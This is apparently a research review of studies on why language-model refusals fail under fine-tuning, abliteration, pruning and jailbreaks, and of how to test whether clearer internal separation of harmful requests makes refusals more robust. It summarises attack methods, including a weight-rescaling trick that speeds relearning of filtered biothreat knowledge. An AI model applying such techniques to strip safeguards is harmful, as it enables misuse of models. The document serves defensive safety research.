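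Freezing layers did help against very small attacks. After fine-tuning on five harmful examples, Llama with frozen layers still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests, compared with at most 5% without the defence. With the same number of layers frozen at the other end of the model, it refused only 16% to 24%. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25, so it suits a company whose customers' data contains a few harmful examples by accident.

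Freezing also made some answers less harmful even when the model no longer refused. A safety classifier rated 23% to 63% of the answers from OLMo-2-13B unsafe, compared with 89% to 95% without freezing. In one case, Llama repeated a request for a data-stealing program and added that it was "highly illegal and unethical".

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, place the damage later in the model. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on 100 harmless examples. A Llama model that had received 256 extra refusal examples went from answering none of the harmful requests to answering 85.7%. These runs updated all the weights. With LoRA, the same model answered 24.5%. Updating all the weights also hurt general ability. The standard Llama chat model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%.

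Guo and colleagues argue that refusal depends on a narrow pathway in the last layers, and that fine-tuning disrupts this pathway while the representation of harm survives. Part of their evidence is sharpness, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect the probability of a response. After fine-tuning, sharpness in the last layer's MLP was 11.2 times higher for refusals but only 1.2 times higher for correct answers to science questions.

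The rise in sharpness could be a consequence of weaker refusal. Guo and colleagues calculate sharpness from the gradient of the log probability of a refusal. If the model gives a token of that refusal the probability p, the gradient of ln p with respect to the token's logit is 1 − p, and sharpness grows roughly with its square. A fall in p from 0.97 to 0.90 would therefore multiply sharpness by about

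(0.10 / 0.03)² ≈ 11

This does not explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers, so the last layers may still be special in some way.

Their patching experiment is also weaker evidence than it looks. Copying the original model's final-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the margin by which refusal token scores had exceeded compliance token scores. Only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after the final layer, so this is almost the same as copying the original model's first word. Lee and colleagues use the equivalent patch only as an upper bound for their other measurements. Cao and colleagues found that the loss of separation began between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, which is also evidence against a fault confined to the last layers.

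Guo and colleagues' repairs are better evidence that fine-tuning removed little from the models. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. Starting the answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model trained with 256 extra refusal examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in one trained with 10,000. The researchers conclude that the models still recognise harm.

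However, such repairs show recognition only if the model still answers harmless requests, and Guo and colleagues did not report how often it refused them. When Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction back into a Qwen model, its refusal rate on harmful requests recovered to 98%, but it also refused 66% of plainly harmless ones.

### Safety trained with probes

Developers could also use probes to train safety into a model and hope that it lasts. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trained Mistral 7B and the Llama model without a refusal direction, penalising activations that a probe scored as harmful while the model wrote its answers. When the probes were frozen, training shifted the activations until the probes no longer scored them as harmful, but the answers stayed harmful. Updating the probes as the model changed made the answers much safer.

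Separability barely changed. Newly fitted probes distinguished harmful from harmless answers with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89 before training and 0.85 to 0.90 afterwards. These probes classified answers rather than requests, but this is another case in which safety improved greatly without harmful and harmless content becoming easier to separate.

The Llama models lost their new safety after fine-tuning. The researchers trained them on 400 conversations, then scored their answers to 40 harmful requests on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful).

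| Model | Before fine-tuning | After harmless conversations | After a mix with 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Model trained with 16 updated probes | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Fine-tuning on harmless conversations removed the safety that the probes had instilled but barely affected the ordinary chat model. Abliteration, by contrast, raised the ordinary model's score from 0.09 to 0.76 but raised the scores of the models trained with updated probes by at most 0.07. A model that resists one change to its weights may therefore be vulnerable to another.

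*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* suggests, without testing this, that further training easily overrides the small LoRA update that contained the new safety training. The ordinary model's resilience probably also depends on the fine-tuning data, since fine-tuning on harmless instructions did break the safety of a closely related Llama model in experiments by Cao and colleagues and by Guo and colleagues.

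### Measuring damage and forecasting it

A developer choosing a model to fine-tune needs to predict how well its refusals will hold. The correlation of −0.87 doesn't show that separability can predict this, because it was measured only in models that had already changed. The probe at the template's last token may also be measuring much the same thing as the refusal rate. In the original models, it flagged 47% to 83% of the harmless requests written to look harmful, which chat models often refuse, while the probe at the request's last token flagged only 1% to 6%.

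Cao and colleagues made one comparison that tests whether the original model's scores predict which individual harmful requests a model will answer after fine-tuning. In the fine-tuned models, scores at the template's last token separated the harmful requests that a model answered from those it still refused, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96. The original model's scores for the same requests separated them less well, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.68. Most of the harmful requests that the fine-tuned models answered were therefore not ones that the original model had scored as borderline.

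A model's original separation also cannot explain why some of its fine-tuned versions are safer than others, since they all start from the same value. Llama-3.1-8B answered 0.3% of the harmful requests after fine-tuning on the mathematics problems and 34% to 59% after fine-tuning on Alpaca. In Qwen3-14B, changing only the random seed of the Code-Alpaca run raised the share answered from 10% to 36%. Data selection offers only limited protection. When Guo and colleagues chose the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training, Llama still answered 53% of the harmful requests, compared with 76% for random examples.

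Separation before fine-tuning might still help predict which models will resist it best. We can't tell from Cao and colleagues' results, because they give each d′ only as a share of its original value, and the original AUROCs are too close to 1 to rank the models. Resistance did vary between models. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised harmful compliance by 34 to 58 points in Llama-3.1-8B but by only 11 to 20 points in Qwen3-32B.

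Separability measured early in fine-tuning comes closer to predicting which runs will weaken refusal. After 25 of the 200 training steps, the runs that would end with weakened refusal retained a median of 50% of their separation at the template's last token, while compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. In seven of the eight models, all of these runs already retained less separation than any run that would keep its refusals. But compliance had not risen in the typical run that kept its refusals, so testing the models' answers might have given the same warning. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proposes a forecast based on how far a fine-tuning update overlaps with weights that matter for safety, rather than on separability.

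None of these studies shows that a loss of separation causes the loss of refusal. Training a model to answer whatever it is asked could change both its activations at the template's last token and the first words it writes. Separation falls before compliance has fully risen, but this doesn't establish causation, because the judge marks each answer only as compliant or not. A gradual change in the model's inclination to comply would therefore appear in the probe's scores before it changed many answers.

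Preserving the separation during fine-tuning would be a more direct test. *RefusalGuard* (2026) found that refusal-related directions drift as fine-tuning on ten harmful examples makes a model less safe, and it proposes protecting those directions during fine-tuning. The closest causal evidence so far comes from Lee and colleagues, who restored only the main direction along which attacked activations differed from the originals. In OLMo-2-13B, this brought back 89% to 100% of the refusals that copying the whole activation had restored. The figure was at most 39% in Llama-3.1-8B and 21% in Yi-1.5-9B.

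## Whether harm is better represented sharply, diffusely or not at all

The contrast between OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B suggests that models differ in how much their safety depends on a single direction. Researchers disagree about whether this dependence is good. If one direction accounts for most of a model's response to harm, a developer can monitor it with a probe that takes little compute and strengthen it by steering. But an attacker can also remove it, as abliteration removes the refusal direction. Spreading the response over many directions would leave no single target but would make it harder to monitor. Developers could instead keep harmful material out of the training data, so that an attacker who defeats the refusals can recover less of it.

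Refusal and the ability to write harmful answers are both easier to delete when they are concentrated, which helps an attacker who wants to remove the first but also a developer who wants to remove the second.

### A score that counts separation as fragility

Google's scanner treats wide separation as a sign of safety. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *SKIN-DEEP*, propose a score that treats it as a sign of fragility, unless it lies along a reference refusal direction. For a model with L layers, the score is

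Σ (ℓ/L) |d_ℓ| (1 − |cos(v_ℓ, r_ℓ)|), summed over layers ℓ = 1 to L

Here v_ℓ is a direction along which activations vary much more in the chat model than in its base version, and d_ℓ is the d′ between harmful and harmless requests along v_ℓ. The reference direction r_ℓ is the difference between the mean activations for harmful and harmless requests. The factor ℓ/L gives later layers more weight. Three-quarters of the way through a model, a d′ of 3 adds 2.03 to the score if the cosine between v_ℓ and r_ℓ is 0.1, but only 0.9 if it is 0.6.

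The two quantities in the formula are not independent. Let Δ be the vector from the harmless average to the harmful average, and s the spread of the scores along v. Since r is Δ scaled to length one,

|d| = ‖Δ‖ |cos| / s

The classes therefore have no separation along a direction perpendicular to r, and a layer's contribution is proportional to |cos|(1 − |cos|). If ‖Δ‖/s is 10, cosines of 0.1 and 0.9 both contribute 0.9 before the depth weighting, although d′ is 1 in the first case and 9 in the second. So a model that barely separates the classes along v can get the same score as one that separates them cleanly. The reference direction may also reflect harmfulness as much as refusal, because for the scores below the researchers read it at the last token of prompts without a chat template.

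Lee and colleagues tested the score by using LoRA to fine-tune seven chat models on up to 200 harmless Alpaca examples, then counting how many of 50 harmful requests each model answered.

| Model | Peak d′ | Fragility score | Answered: before | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.38 | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 68% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.46 | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% |
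| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.72 | 1.469 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.44 | 1.597 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.01 | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.28 | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 3.93 | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Peak separation does not predict which model ends below 100%. Gemma, the only one that did, had a higher peak d′ than Llama but a lower one than Tulu. The peak values also depend heavily on the procedure. Fitting directions on half of the prompts and testing them on the other half gave Llama a d′ of 3.23, which moved it from last to first among the four models in the main comparison.

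The fragility score does better, because Gemma has the lowest score of the seven. But this result rests on one model at one training size. Gemma answered every request after 10, 25, 50, 100 and 150 examples, and its average fell to 68% only after 200, with a range of 48% to 80% over three runs. Five models were safe to begin with, so whichever one stood out would have the lowest score of the five one time in five by chance. The results after five examples support the score a little more, since Tulu had the highest score and was the only one of those five models to break that early.

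The attack was also so effective that it left little room for models to differ. Five examples were enough to get answers to 100% of harmful requests, whereas the Llama model that Cao and colleagues trained on 1,600 Alpaca examples answered at most 59%.

Gemma's score is low largely because of the cosine term. Its average cosine was 0.33, compared with 0.10 to 0.26 for the other three models in the main comparison. Lee and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that this overlap protects a model. Their ablations give further reason to doubt that it does. The team removed one direction at a time from a single layer and measured how many of 100 harmful requests each model refused.

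| Model | No ablation | Direction of most variance | Direction used in the score | Reference refusal direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 2% | 17% | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86% | 84% | 86% | 68% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 31% | 8% | 9% | 13% | 28% |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22% | 17% | 11% | 6% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4% | 0% | 5% | 2% | 5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96% | 93% | 96% | 92% | 96% |

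The most effective direction differed between models, and ablating the direction used in the score clearly reduced refusal only in Mistral-7B-v0.2. A developer who assumed that the same kind of direction controls refusal in every model would often have monitored the wrong one.

None of these ablations clearly reduced refusal in Gemma. Its refusals may depend on many directions, or its later layers may restore what an edit to one layer removes. On other measurements, Gemma looks concentrated rather than diffuse. Its reference direction had a cosine of 0.64 with the direction of most variance. In the other three main models, no leading direction had a cosine above 0.33 with the reference direction.

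### Pruning the ability to write harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for concentration in the weights that produce harmful answers, not in the activations that represent harmful requests. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken versions of each model and gave every weight W a score,

I(W) = W × ∂(loss)/∂W

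where the loss is higher the less likely the model is to write the harmful answer. Setting W to zero changes the loss by about −I(W), so a weight with a large negative score supports harmful answers. The researchers set the most negative weights to zero, but spared those that also mattered for ordinary instructions.

Pruning removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. The table shows average harmfulness before and after pruning, scored by StrongREJECT from 0 to 1.

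| Attack | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with a persona | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Prompt with 256 invented examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on the harmless Dolly data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning made the models refuse more often, including on some harmless financial questions, but the extra refusals don't fully explain the drop in harmfulness. Harmfulness also fell sharply when the researchers disabled refusal, and the pruned models then often wrote incoherent text. The models kept most of their general abilities, with the largest loss in following instructions. Pruning the weights that supported malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm, so different kinds of harm shared weights.

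Orgad and colleagues call harmful generation separable if pruning can reduce it while largely preserving other abilities. This differs from linear separability, and it seems to come from safety training. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, pruning gave a better trade-off between reducing harmfulness and preserving accuracy on trivia questions in the chat model than in the base model.

In the OLMo-3-7B checkpoints after pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse, and the benefit collapsed once the researchers disabled refusal. From preference training (DPO) onwards, pruning reduced harmful answers even without refusal. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had instruction tuning but no explicit safety training, showed no separability when the researchers disabled its refusals. The later OLMo checkpoints have also had more training of every kind, and the researchers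 say that only a controlled experiment could isolate the effect of safety training.

If safety training does concentrate the ability to generate harmful content in a few weights, that helps a developer who can delete those weights before release. However, fine-tuning the pruned models on harmful examples largely restored this ability, though some of the new answers resembled harmful instructions without containing anything usable.

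Pruned models could still judge whether a request was harmful and explain why, at least after the researchers bypassed their extra refusals. The weights for detecting, explaining, refusing and generating harmful content hardly overlapped, so a probe for harmful requests can't show whether a model can carry them out.

### Traces of earlier harmful training

Two models can refuse equally often and still differ in how easily harmful training changes them. In *DANGERLENS*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) created such pairs from Qwen1.5 models of three sizes. One model in each pair received safety training on 1,000 examples. The other first learned to give harmful answers to 1,000 requests and then received the same safety training. Both models then answered fewer than 1% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

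The researchers used a Jacobian lens to look for a difference inside the models as they answered harmful requests. The lens converts an activation from a middle layer into a ranking of words that the activation makes more likely later on. At each of four points in an answer, the researchers took the top 20 words and had another language model count those that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. In one example, "phishing" appeared in 5 of 72 such lists while the model was refusing. After training on 200 harmful examples, the model used the word in an unsafe answer to the same request.

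They then gave both models in each pair the same harmful training. The table shows the average difference between the two histories. A positive value means the measure was higher for the model that had harmful training earlier. Differences in attack success are in percentage points.

| Model | Extra harmful words per list of 20 | Extra attack success: 200 examples | 800 examples | 1,000 examples |
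|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.07 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.11 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.07 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

The 4B model had both the largest internal difference and the largest early difference in behaviour, as expected if the lens could be used to predict the effect of later training. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three model sizes, and the early advantage at 4B had disappeared by 800 examples. At 7B, attack success after 200 examples varied by seven or eight points between runs, more than the difference between the histories.

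A shared cause could also produce the pattern. Earlier harmful training may make words such as "phishing" easier to read with the lens and separately make the model easier to retrain. To show that the lens's readings predict later harm, Yang and colleagues would have to compare the two across individual runs and types of request. They describe a regression that would do this, with 72 observations from nine training runs, but don't report its result.

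The internal difference is also small, about one extra harmful word in every 9 to 15 lists, and it depends on the lens used to measure it. A simpler lens that skips the Jacobian step, run once at each model size, showed no clear difference in the smallest model and about half the difference or less in the other two.

If the readings turn out to predict later harm, models in which harmful content is less accessible would be preferable. This wouldn't be a reason to avoid recognising harmful requests clearly, because the lens counts words for committing harm and leaves out words that only identify a danger or express a refusal.

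### Keeping the material out of training

In *Deep Ignorance*, the filtering study that Barez and colleagues describe, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the most direct way to make harmful content inaccessible, which is to leave it out of the training data. They trained models from scratch with and without text on biological threats. The stronger of their two filters removed every document with two or more blocklisted terms, which made up 8.4% of the pretraining documents.

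The unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the strongly filtered one 34.7% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, which excluded questions that models could guess from the answer options. Random guessing would score 25%. Filtering did not noticeably reduce general abilities.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They still did poorly after 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breakers but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

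The filtered models could still use harmful information in a prompt, and they did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breakers blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such a passage. An attacker who can find the right documents may therefore need little knowledge from the model.

The same approach was much less effective against toxic and generally harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two of another team's 1.7-billion-parameter chat models, one trained on ordinary data and one on data with such text filtered out. The model trained on filtered data was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers and considerably more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of them.

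They explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. A protocol for handling a virus consists of precise facts found in few documents, so a model that never saw them can't easily produce them. Being rude or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special facts, and a model can pick up the behaviour from a few examples. This would also explain why adding toxic text to pretraining made toxicity easier to control in experiments. Exposure may help a model recognise and avoid a style of behaviour, but it would also teach the model any dangerous facts in the text.

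The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate it. The biology models were larger, had no chat training and were tested on knowledge, while the toxicity models were small chat models tested on whether they complied with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues also didn't measure how separable harmful requests were in the filtered models. A model without knowledge of pathogens might even recognise a request for a biological weapon less reliably.

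### Removed information can return quickly

It may seem that a model with no information about a harmful task must take a long time to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, proved that this does not follow. Suppose a model has one weight a and gives the output aX, where the input X is either 1 or −1 and the correct answer is X itself. With a = 0, the output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The squared-error loss is

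½(a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 therefore moves a to 1, where every answer is right. The model had no information about the answer, but its input already contained everything it needed, and one update was enough to connect the two. A filtered language model could similarly have learned enough general biology to pick up dangerous material quickly.

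How fast a model learns also depends on how its weights are scaled. An attention layer multiplies query values by key values, so multiplying all the query weights by 8 and dividing all the key weights by 8 leaves every output unchanged. But the gradient on the key weights becomes 8 times larger while the weights become 8 times smaller, so a gradient descent step at the same learning rate changes them 64 times as much relative to their size. For the query weights, the relative change is 64 times smaller. An attacker can rescale the weights this way in a single pass over them, without any training data.

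Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*, then fine-tuned them for 293 steps on questions about biological threats. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | Query weights multiplied by | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
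| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling let the filtered model match the unfiltered one on the training questions. Conversely, rescaling the unfiltered model slowed its learning enough that it did slightly worse than the filtered one on held-out questions. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the protection measured in *Deep Ignorance* was an artefact of how the weights happened to be scaled.

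That conclusion is too strong for these numbers. Rescaling reduced the unfiltered model's lead on held-out questions from 14.7 points to 6.0 but did not remove it, and held-out questions test knowledge better than questions the model has trained on. An attacker would also choose the fastest version of each model, so the fair comparison is between both models at their best scalings, rather than between a rescaled filtered model and an unchanged unfiltered one. Finally, training for 293 steps on test questions is a different attack from training for 10,000 steps on scientific papers.

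The proof does not depend on these experiments. It rules out certifying a model as resistant merely because the harmful information is absent. The same rescaling is also a problem for predicting resistance to fine-tuning from separability. Multiplying the query weights and dividing the key weights by the same factor leaves the activations between layers unchanged, so every probe on them gives the same d′ before and after, but fine-tuning can proceed at a very different speed.

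## Experiments that would decide between the views

Rescaling a model's weights changes how fast it learns without changing its separability. Deciding between the views requires more experiments like this, which deliberately change one property. Comparing released models can't decide between them, because models from different companies also differ in pretraining data, general ability and refusal training. These tend to vary together, so comparing more released models would not separate their effects.

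Chance in training adds to the problem. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 models of one billion parameters. They did three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets, then made two safety-trained versions of each resulting base model, using the same examples in a different order. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared the prompts' success rates across models. The correlation in success rates was 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models from different runs on the same data, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data.

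Which jailbreaks work on a model depends mainly on its particular pretraining run. Fixing the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data, barely reduces this variation. Models from repeated runs with the same seed correlated at only 0.844, because tiny numerical differences between runs grow during training. An experiment on separability therefore needs several independent runs in each group.

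In the toy model of refusal, R = a + k·s, the odds of refusing depend on a default tendency a, the harm score s, and the strength k of the link between that score and refusal. Researchers can change the gap in s between harmful and harmless requests by changing the pretraining text, adding a loss, or erasing information about harm. They can change k by retraining the later layers.

### Varying harmful text in pretraining

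Researchers could pretrain models on the same clean text plus different amounts of text about harmful subjects, then give them identical safety training. Li and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text this way, but they did two runs per mixture and tested steering instead of refusal. The control models should receive an equal amount of other specialised text, such as mathematics, in case any extra training affects how well safety training lasts.

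The main confound is that harmful text can teach a model dangerous facts and refusal as well as how to recognize harm. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) applied the same abliteration to models with different pretraining data and found that adding refusals to the data reduced the attack's effect. This reduction may have had nothing to do with better recognition of harm.

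Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran an experiment close to the one described here. They made six copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter model and trained each on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. One copy's text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. After identical instruction training, this safety-text copy and the copy trained on ordinary web text refused harmful requests about equally often. Both then had the same preference training (DPO) for helpfulness, which reduced the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Training on mathematical text did not make the drop smaller.

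Pretraining text can therefore affect how well refusals last, even in models that look equally safe beforehand. But Lu and colleagues measured refusal, not separability, and the safety-text copy also refused more harmless requests. A classifier of harmful answers showed at most a weak difference between the two copies. In the toy model's terms, the safety text may have raised a, the general tendency to refuse, without widening the gap in s. The protection shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5 when the researchers started from a model that had already seen four trillion tokens, so a small amount of safety text may do little for a fully trained model.

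### Adding a separation loss and a placebo

A more direct approach is to fine-tune models with a loss that pushes harmful and harmless activations apart. Control models would get the same loss applied to an irrelevant attribute, such as whether a request is about food or technology. This attribute must be equally common among harmful and harmless requests, or separating requests by it would also separate harmful from harmless ones. Both groups should be trained on the same requests and refusal examples, and their activations should move about equally far.

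The placebo matters because moving activations can make a model safer simply by disrupting it. *AnchorRep* (2026) pushes a model's representations of harmful prompts away from those of a reference model. Training with this loss alone brought attack success close to zero, but at the strength required, it also worsened answers to harmless requests. Contrastive training and *HARC* don't isolate the effect of separation either, because both change more than the distance between the classes.

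The two groups should also refuse plain harmful requests equally often before any attack. Refusal rates near 100% are too coarse for this check. Suppose one model refuses 98% of plain requests and another 99.9%, and an attack lowers the log odds of refusal by 5 in both. The first model would refuse 25% of the attacked requests and the second 87%. Researchers should therefore match the odds of a refusal token as well as the refusal rate. They should adjust the refusal training to achieve this, because discarding the models that fail to match could leave two unusual groups.

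### Removing linear information about harm

If separability protects a model, removing it should make refusals easier to break. During safety training, researchers could penalise any difference between the average harmful and harmless activations while still training the model to refuse. In the control group, they would remove linear information about an irrelevant attribute instead.

The penalty can apply only to earlier layers and to the request's own tokens. A model's first word depends on an almost linear reading of its final activation at the template's last token, so if the model reliably opens with "I" for harmful requests and "Here" for harmless ones, a flat boundary must separate the two classes there.

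The main confound is that information can survive in another form. *INSEP* (2026), a defence against abliteration, trained Llama-3.2-1B until the AUROC along its refusal direction was 0.488, no better than guessing, but another linear direction could still separate the classes. With a frozen probe, researchers would have concluded that the information was gone, so they need to fit new probes after training, including nonlinear ones.

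### Changing the link with separability fixed

A simple way to change only the link between the harm score and refusal is to freeze the early layers, which keeps d′ fixed there, and retrain the later ones. Researchers would train one group of models to refuse more firmly when the harm score is high, a second group to respond less to the score, and a control group on neutral examples.

Lee and colleagues in effect ran the weakening half of the experiment when their harmful fine-tuning removed refusals from a model with 18 frozen layers. The strengthening half is more useful to developers. Its main confound is a rise in a, which makes the model refuse all requests more often, whereas a stronger link should increase refusals of harmful requests without changing refusals of harmless ones. Because d′ could still change in the later layers, researchers should also measure the contrast between harmful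 and harmless activations separately at the request and at the start of the answer, as Chowdhury and colleagues did.

### What each view predicts

| Experiment | Clearer separation makes a model safer | Separability says little | Safety depends on the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful text in pretraining | Robustness rises with d′ | Robustness does not follow d′ | Robustness rises only if the model acts on the clearer signal |
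| Separation loss | Fewer successful attacks than with the placebo | Same as the placebo | Fewer successful attacks if the link is strong, little change if it is weak |
| Linear harm information removed | More successful attacks than with the placebo | Same as the placebo | More successful attacks if refusal relied on that information |
| Link strengthened, d′ fixed | Little change | No firm prediction | Fewer successful attacks |

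The optimistic view and the link view make similar predictions for a separation loss in a model with a strong link. Researchers could tell the views apart by combining the separation loss with a change to the link. The table shows the toy model's results with a = −4 for an attack that lowers the harm score of every harmful request by 4.

| Gap between the classes | Attacked requests refused: strong link (k = 1) | Attacked requests refused: weak link (k = 0.25) |
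|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 5% |
| 12 | 98% | 12% |

The wider gap raises the refusal rate by 48 percentage points when the link is strong but by only 7 when it is weak. If separation protected a model regardless of the link's strength, the two gains would be similar.

### Testing whether the benefit passes through separability

Suppose training with a separation loss cuts attack success from 40% to 20%. The improvement may come from the wider gap between harmful and harmless content, or from another effect of the loss, such as making the model more likely to refuse any request. Separability mediates only the part of the improvement that comes from the wider gap.

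Researchers can test this by running the treated model on each attack while setting its harm score to the untreated model's score for the same prompt. If attack success rises to 35%, then 15 points of the 20-point reduction, or 75%, came through the harm score. If it stays at 20%, the loss worked in some other way. Comparing treated and untreated models with the same d′ is less reliable, because an unmeasured property could affect both d′ and robustness.

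Chang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the refusal direction, to find out why models from different pretraining runs are vulnerable to different jailbreaks. For each prompt, they set one model's score along its own refusal direction to the score of a model from another run, after putting both on a common scale. They then measured what they call closure:

closure = (correlation after the edit − correlation before) / (correlation within one run − correlation before)

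In the first three pairs, adding one score per prompt raised the correlation between the two models' vulnerabilities from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90. Two models from the same run have a correlation of about 0.98, and over 12 pairings the scores closed an average of 49% of the gap to that level. When the researchers gave the same scores to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike, so the effect did not come from adding any set of scores.

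These results concern the refusal signal just before the answer, in models trained on a single data recipe. A test of separability would have to repeat the experiment with harm scores measured at the request. It would also share the limits of steering and ablation, so the edits should stay within the normal range of scores. Chang and colleagues' edits were typically smaller than one standard deviation.

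### How many models the experiments need

Testing a single model is an unreliable way to judge the data recipe used to train it. Chang and colleagues estimate that one model's average vulnerability to jailbreaks typically differs from the recipe's long-run average by 3.44 percentage points. In 23.4% of their comparisons using one model from each of two recipes, the ranking was the reverse of the one based on all six models per recipe.

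The number of independent runs that each group needs is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference the experiment should detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With σ = 3.44 and δ = 5 points, n is 2 × 7.84 × 11.83 / 25 = 7.4, which rounds up to 8 runs. The compute column uses Chang and colleagues' figures of about 745 hours on an H200 chip to pretrain one model and 32 hours to train it for safety and test it.

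| Difference to detect | Runs per group | H200-hours for two groups |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 8 | about 12,400 |
| 3 points | 21 | about 32,600 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of runs needed when samples are small, and a t-test would need about one more run per group. If the researchers test four main outcomes and lower the false-alarm rate to 1.25% for each to correct for multiple tests, they need 11 and 30 runs.

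Sampling more responses from each model would barely reduce the error of 3.44 points. The error comes mainly from differences between base models (a standard deviation of 2.7 points) and between repeats of the safety training (2.1), while sampling adds only 0.15. Training two base models once each reduces the error to 2.43 points, while repeating the safety training four times on one base model reduces it only to 2.93.

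Experiments that begin after pretraining need far fewer base models because they can apply both the treatment and the placebo to each one. Differences between base models then cancel, which leaves σ at 2.1. By the same formula, detecting a difference of 5 points requires 3 base models and detecting 3 points requires 8, plus about two more because the samples are again small. These numbers assume that the treatment works equally well on every base model. Researchers could avoid pretraining altogether by using the 75 public base models that Chang and colleagues started from.

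These calculations use scores from an automated judge that misses many refusals. The judge put average vulnerability at 52.8%, but an audit against human labels reduced this to 27.8%. If the judge's errors are similar in both groups, a measured difference of 5 points corresponds to a true difference of about 2.6. The estimate of σ comes from small models under fixed jailbreaks. Results may vary more after fine-tuning, so a pilot study should measure this variation first.

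### Measuring robustness

The experiments should use many attacks, including whole types not used to train or tune the models. When two models were trained on the same data in separate runs, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both only 27% of the time. With only one or two templates, researchers could mistake this variation for an effect of the treatment.

An adaptive evaluation should give the attacker the same amount of compute against each group. Against a model trained with a separation loss, the attacker would search for prompts that lower the model's harm score.

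Fine-tuning tests should cover both harmless instructions and harmful examples, using datasets of several sizes. About 160 harmful examples were enough to break the model trained with *HARC*, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used 3,900 examples in their attacks on chat models. A single large attack could break every model and hide real differences between them, so the number of examples needed to reach a given level of harm is a better measure.

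Researchers also need to measure over-refusal. They can measure both over-refusal and d′ using pairs of harmful and harmless requests with the same topic and form. Among the instructions Chang and colleagues used to find harm directions, 84% of the harmful ones ended in a word rather than punctuation, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. When the requests differ in form like this, a treatment could appear to change d′ merely by changing how the model represents punctuation.

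### Results that would refute each view

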